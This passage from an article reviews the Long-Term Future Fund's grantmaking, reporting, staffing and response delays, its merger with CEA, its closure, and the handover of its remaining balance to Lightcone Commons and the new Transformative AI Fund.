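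He added that they could not have been as rigorous even with more time. There are no randomised trials of ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, and it is often unclear whether a project will do good or harm. The fund saw its grants as seed money for projects that might turn out very well, and hoped that larger funders would take over the ones that did. Zhang suggested that donors who wanted firmer evidence give to established organisations such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, but warned that these were still much more speculative than GiveWell's recommendations.

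His answer explains why a $5,000 grant for a student's laptop and living costs would get a quick look. It is less convincing for this grant, which was two and a half times the average. Only nine of the 129 grants described in the June 2024 report were for $100,000 or more, so the managers could have taken extra care over grants of that size. Zhang's argument also doesn't settle whether the video game was a good idea.

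Another reader thought this modesty was hard to reconcile with Parikh's earlier remark that many of the projects existing funders were passing over seemed to those funders either harmful or of little potential benefit. If the managers could judge each project only roughly, they also had reason to be less sure about the ones they rejected.

### Public reporting

After Bergal made public reports optional, some donors worried that they could no longer see where their money was going. Parikh, who had recently become interim head of EA Funds, told one of them that EA Funds passed private grants to private funders so that ordinary donors would not pay for work they knew little about. He said EA Funds was mostly for people happy to rely on its managers' judgement.

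Someone objected to this answer because Giving What We Can was recommending such funds to "most people", who had no way to tell whether the managers' judgement was good. The first four funds on its list belonged to EA Funds.

Bergal and colleagues reported that 52 of the 327 grantees between January 2022 and April 2023 had asked for no public report. Those 52 received $1.41 million. In the next eleven months, 13 grantees asked for the same, and another 25 asked the fund to withhold their names. Those 38 received $1.32 million, about a quarter of what the fund paid out in that period. The reports do not give the share of these grants that came from private funders.

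Zhang had become somewhat warier of anonymous grants. He thought anonymity was originally meant for people with sensitive personal circumstances or dangerous information, and suspected that some grantees now chose it because having a public funder could be annoying. At least one other manager disagreed. Zhang put the anonymous share at about 10% of grants, but 25 out of 141 grants is nearly 18%.

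The LTFF has made more than 820 grants over its lifetime, totaling just under $35 million, according to the latest overall figures in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The fund's two detailed reports for January 2022 to March 2024 cover 468 of those grants and about half the money. Lundin promised that the new fund would publish reports every quarter at first, with some assessment of impact and totals by subject and grant size that include private grants.

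### Grantees' results

The fund published some information about what its grantees achieved. Gabriel Mukobi received $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford. He produced several papers, got into four of the six PhD programmes he applied to, and graduated early enough that he did not need the full amount. Joshua Clymer used $1,500 of computing time to test whether models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks would also follow them on hard ones. He found that they did not naturally do so, and he published a paper and a set of tests.

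Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had a more mixed record. A typical video got 100,000 to 200,000 views, which was very good for the subject. But he had released no videos for about a year until he published a long one shortly before the report came out. Zhang doubted that his other projects were as valuable as the videos, while the principal investigator still thought them significantly better than the fund's marginal grants.

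Logan Smith and Hoagy Cunningham may have produced the most important research in the report. They used sparse autoencoders, which break down a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Anthropic published similar work around the same time, and Zhang believed it later hired some of the independent researchers the LTFF had funded in this area. He considered the research as a whole among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in the field told him that Anthropic's version was much more valuable, because only Anthropic had shown that the method was worth pursuing. Zhang found this plausible but lacked the technical knowledge to judge.

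These cases show that some grants led to useful work, but they can't show how often that happened, because Zhang picked grants he found interesting and warned that they were probably unrepresentative. In December 2024, he suggested that readers think of people they respected in AI safety and search for their names together with "LTFF". Such a search would find successful people the fund had supported but miss grantees who had achieved little, and it could not show who would have succeeded without the money. Zhang acknowledged that a full case for the fund would need cost-effectiveness analyses and comparisons with other ways of spending the money.

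There is little outside evidence of what the fund's grantees achieved. Giving What We Can had evaluated the LTFF as a grantmaker before relying on it, but the June 2024 report, Zhang's case for the fund and the closure announcement do not cite any outside evaluation of grantees' results. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh wrote that the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and gave this as the main reason for not passing its name to a new team. Giving What We Can likewise decided that it could not apply its evaluation of the LTFF to the new fund.

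## Staffing, delays and the decision to close

### Part-time managers

The LTFF relied on part-time grantmakers who spent a small part of their working week on grants and most of it on the kind of work the fund supported, such as running organisations, AI safety research or policy. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh argued that full-time grantmakers rarely understand any one area as deeply. He said they struggle to back promising but unfashionable ideas because they have little contact with technical work or the reality of building an organisation. He also thought they were slower to change direction, partly because of commitments they had already made to the community.

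When Linch and colleagues took questions in September 2023, Habryka estimated that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. He guessed that Open Philanthropy's longtermist community-building team made 350 to 450 with seven or eight people. By these estimates, Open Philanthropy's team made about a third as many grants per person, though its grants were much larger.

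It also left little time for each application. Even if they had done nothing else, 1.5 full-time staff could have spent only about three hours on each of the 878 applications from the year to March 2023. Habryka said the managers had recently been too overwhelmed to discuss many grants with one another.

The fund's managers had to divide their time between it and their main jobs. Zhang thought some of the LTFF's past problems arose because Bergal was unsure whether her time was better spent there or at Open Philanthropy. In *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair*, he wrote that relying entirely on part-time managers made it hard to plan or move quickly. The managers also never seemed to have time to give applicants regular, detailed feedback.

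### Slow replies to applicants

From January 2022 to April 2023, the fund's median response time was 29 days. The mean over its whole history was 54 days. If the median over its whole history was also about 29 days, the slower half of applicants waited at least 79 days on average.

When a reader asked about the delays in September 2023, Zhang called them "obviously very bad" and said the shortage of money was probably making them worse. The managers were holding applications that passed the old funding bar but not the new one, in case more donations arrived, and trying to refer them to other funders. Zhang was putting fundraising ahead of replies. Eth added that borderline decisions took longer under the higher bar because the managers were choosing between better projects.

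Ryan Carey, a forum user, thought the fund was malfunctioning severely. Its website still promised a reply within eight weeks, although replies took about two months on average, even counting the easy decisions. He understood that applicants sometimes had to send several emails after the deadline and then wait weeks longer to learn the status of their applications. He accepted that the LTFF was short of money and that the field needed an alternative to Open Philanthropy. But if the managers could not "get it together on a basic level", part of him thought donors should look for that alternative elsewhere.

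Zhang apologised for the website and accepted this last point. He told readers that Manifund was probably faster and that they might want to donate there. Parikh disagreed with both. He had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, and did not see how Carey could know that the LTFF was slower than average. In 16 months its mostly part-time managers had evaluated more than 1,000 applications and recommended about $13 million in grants while dealing with the aftermath of FTX. But Parikh agreed that the fund could be much faster. He and Zhang also agreed that it should give applicants more accurate estimates, though they doubted that doing so earlier would have increased its impact by more than 10%.

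Carey replied to Parikh that the LTFF was still missing its own standard. The next day Abraham Rowe, a commenter who had done a lot of nonprofit fundraising, guessed that two months was faster than about 80% of institutional funders and that three to six months was typical. Rowe's guess makes it plausible that the LTFF was fast for a funder, but Carey was right to hold it to its own standard, because an applicant deciding whether to turn down a job needs to know when the answer will come.

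Habryka thought it unfair to judge the fund after such a large increase in its workload, and Carey accepted that a temporary surge could cause serious trouble. A reader called Rebecca was less forgiving because the managers had had between eight months and two years to adapt. She suggested automatic deadline reminders, but Zhang said the managers already had them. He thought that once people ignored one deadline, they found it much easier to ignore the next. He wanted to clear the backlog and then make managers responsible for one another's deadlines.

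Bergal suggested a more drastic change, which was to return to application rounds if the fund could not hire more full-time staff, and a chair in particular, in the next few months. That would have reversed the switch to rolling applications that Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) had reported in *July 2021*.

### The search for a full-time chair

The fund advertised for a chair in October 2023. Zhang wanted someone who understood technical alignment research and preferably lived in the San Francisco Bay Area. He planned to interview about 30 candidates, give them paid trial tasks, and start the successful one on a three-month trial. He guessed that a good chair could add between $500,000 and $5 million of value a year through better decisions and new donations.

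Reliability was high on Zhang's list, because a chair who was slow to approve things would hold everyone up. This was the main reason he did not think he should take the job himself. In his sketch of a typical day, the chair spends 40 minutes evaluating an urgent application whose investigator is on holiday, then another 20 working out how to stop such applications from slipping through.

The fund extended the deadline from 23 October to 17 November. By 21 November it had assessed the first batch of applications but not finished hiring. It seems never to have appointed anyone, since Parikh was interim chair by June 2024 and CEA was still planning to hire a full-time chair in 2026.

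About two years after the advertisement, a reader asked what had happened and whether the fund had granted only $750,000 in 2025. If that figure came from the fund's public database, it excludes private grants and perhaps some recent ones. Even double that amount would be far less than the $5.4 million the LTFF paid out in the eleven months from May 2023.

### The merger with CEA

When calebp and colleagues announced EA Funds' merger with CEA on 30 April 2025, they thought EA Funds was more likely to survive inside CEA than on its own. Much of their case was about administration. EA Funds had only two full-time employees to handle more than $10 million a year and make grants in many countries under complicated rules. CEA was building an operations team that could take over the finances, legal checks and payments.

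They acknowledged that the merger could make it harder for projects competing with CEA to get funding. Grantmakers inside CEA might also favour its interests in ways that nobody could entirely correct. As a partial safeguard, each fund's managers would continue to recommend its grants, and CEA could not move donations between funds.

The merger lengthened waits in the short term. EA Funds would process no new grants in June or July 2025, and anyone who applied after 9 May would wait until at least 1 August. For someone who applied on 10 May, that was a wait of nearly twelve weeks, well beyond the eight-week limit Carey had complained about.

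The merger took effect on 1 July, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's report on 2025 (CEA, 2026), but both organisations remained inside Effective Ventures because leaving was taking longer than planned. CEA described the LTFF as being in "maintenance mode" until CEA could hire a full-time chair. Before Parikh announced the closure, CEA already expected to relaunch the fund with a new name and an updated scope.

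CEA took the Animal Welfare Fund, another of the EA Funds, as its model. Under its full-time chair, Karolina Sarek, that fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. This is good evidence that a full-time chair can help a fund raise money, but it is little evidence about whether full-time staff would choose better AI safety projects, which was Parikh's concern.

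### Parikh's reasons for leaving

Parikh began his explanation by describing how the field had changed since 2017, when the LTFF had been one of the few funders of AI safety. Other funders now ran large programmes for technical research, policy, fieldbuilding and career changes. Employees of AI companies were expected to give away billions of dollars, and many people argued that the field needed more grantmakers to distribute it.

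He did not think evaluators' hours were the main bottleneck. He most wanted the field to get better at noticing important ideas that others had overlooked, and at acting on them. He did not believe full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop that judgement.

He also wrote, however, that grantmaking at CEA benefited greatly from full-time staff, particularly for the many small grants the LTFF specialised in. His two claims are compatible if the fund needed full-time people to process applications and practitioners to judge them. They explain why he did not want to become a full-time grantmaker, but not why a part-time fund had to close.

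Parikh's other reasons explain that better. He and the other managers had found work that seemed more valuable than making grants directly, such as Habryka's work on Lightcone Commons. Parikh was also tired of working within CEA's constraints. Most of the LTFF's grants caused no difficulty, but many of those that excited him most went to individuals, companies or projects close to policy and advocacy. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time and could cause CEA legal trouble or damage its reputation. He found himself considering only what CEA could manage. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable, but he did not want to work that way, and he believed other managers felt the same.

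Zhang had expressed a similar frustration in 2023, before the merger, complaining that EA Funds had most of the drawbacks of belonging to a large organisation, then Effective Ventures, and very few of the benefits. The new fund could still make the kinds of grants that Parikh found difficult, and he understood that CEA was trying to make them easier to process.

Lack of money was not among his reasons. He retired the LTFF's name because an entirely new team working under it would start with a reputation, good or bad, that it had not earned. calebp and colleagues had told donors in 2025 that they would consider renaming a fund if its staff or methods changed sharply, and they thought the LTFF was the most likely case.

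### The remaining balance

The managers decided to give about $2.8 million, three quarters of what was left, to existing applicants and other longtermist projects. The other $0.9 million or so would go to the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), which could then start making grants before raising its own money. Parikh wanted the managers whom donors had trusted with the balance to keep control of most of it. He also did not want to lower the funding bar much just to spend the money.

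Habryka's launch post for Lightcone Commons lists about $2 million from the LTFF in the platform's first round. That would leave roughly $0.8 million for the managers to grant through their usual process. The managers sent applications to the platform if the applicants had agreed to share them, so those applicants did not need to reapply.

Each evaluator on Lightcone Commons ranks projects in the order they would fund them, and decides how much to give one project before the next becomes equally worthwhile. Funders can rank projects the same way. They can also rank evaluators, for instance by following one evaluator's recommendations until a second evaluator's seem just as good. The software combines the rankings and works out which funders pay for which projects.

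When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If the LTFF had $2 million to give and Dustin Moskovitz had $5 million, and both wanted a project to receive $70,000, the LTFF would pay $20,000 and Moskovitz $50,000. If Moskovitz wanted the project to have $100,000, he would pay the last $30,000 alone. No funder can veto another's grant. Funders have two months to pay after committing to their final allocations, and the platform bars those who don't pay in time from future rounds.

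Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, offered $10 million if other funders matched it. The evaluators included Parikh and Habryka, along with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI.

With rounds, some applicants again faced long waits. The first round closed on 23 August 2026, with recommendations due around 23 October, and anyone who applied a day late would wait until about 23 January. For urgent projects, Habryka proposed letting funders give trusted people a budget for immediate grants. If the next round also supported the project, the money it awarded would first repay that budget.

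### Conflicts of interest

Lightcone Commons normally charges funders 3% for the platform and 2% for the evaluators. Lightcone agreed to waive both fees on the LTFF's contribution because its head, Habryka, was also an LTFF manager. The waiver would save about $100,000 on $2 million.

A commenter on Parikh's post welcomed the waiver but thought the choice of grant recipients posed a more important conflict of interest, because in such a small field many of them would probably be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter considered this inevitable, and acceptable if everyone recognised it.

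The waiver did not address that problem. It also left Habryka with an interest in the success of his platform, which gained a funder and many applications from the LTFF. Parikh openly counted helping the platform as one of the plan's advantages. He also managed the ARM Fund, which was putting about $2 million into the round. But sending the money elsewhere would have taken the decisions away from the people LTFF donors had chosen, and other funders on the platform could at least see and criticise most of the evaluations.

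By mid-November 2026 the funders had chosen the first round's grants, and Lightcone Commons had published a report on them. Under the two-month rule, the LTFF's share was due to reach recipients by mid-January 2027 at the latest.

### The Transformative AI Fund

| | LTFF | TAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly part-time managers with other jobs in the field | A full-time team |
| Scope | Broadly longtermist, in practice mostly AI | AI, including its effects on biological and nuclear risks |
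| Grant size | Average of about $43,000 over its lifetime | Typically $10,000 to $150,000, rarely above $300,000 |

Lundin, the new fund's head, had led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation and worked on AI in venture capital. When the fund opened, EA Funds was hiring a programme officer who would spend more than 80% of their time on grantmaking. Parikh stayed on as an adviser. Loïc Watine, who had joined from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action in January 2026, oversaw all four funds as director of EA Funds.

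The TAIF kept the LTFF's interest in early-stage projects but put more emphasis on new organisations. EA Funds argued that the field had plenty of courses and fellowships to train people and too few organisations to employ them. It cited Nan Ransohoff's estimate that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to the amount people intended to give away. If she was right, the field would soon have more money than good organisations to spend it on. A first grant of $25,000 could determine whether someone tried to start one.

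Individuals could still apply, and EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists researcher training among the work the fund supports. But some of the LTFF's smallest grants, such as $1,500 for computing time, were well below the new fund's typical range. The new fund ruled out biosecurity work unrelated to AI, partly because its team knew little about the subject. A small minority of the fund's grants might go to research on questions such as whether AI systems could be sentient.

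EA Funds promised quick and reliable replies but would not publish a target until it could meet one, and it warned that the first few months would be slower. Withholding a target at least avoided repeating the broken promise that had annoyed Carey in 2023. EA Funds' first quarterly report, due before the end of 2026, was to include an update on the fund's performance.

The TAIF had a new team and a different scope, so Giving What We Can planned a new independent evaluation for early 2027, when there should be some grants to examine. In the meantime, it listed the TAIF on its donation platform without recommending it.

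The timing was awkward because Longview was also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, the only other fund that Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund relied on. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements in 2026 and found only one ready for evaluation, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. Both closing funds planned final grant rounds in late 2026. Giving What We Can expected to finish its evaluations in 2027 and, until then, to hold at least part of any donations the Risks and Resilience Fund received from October onwards.
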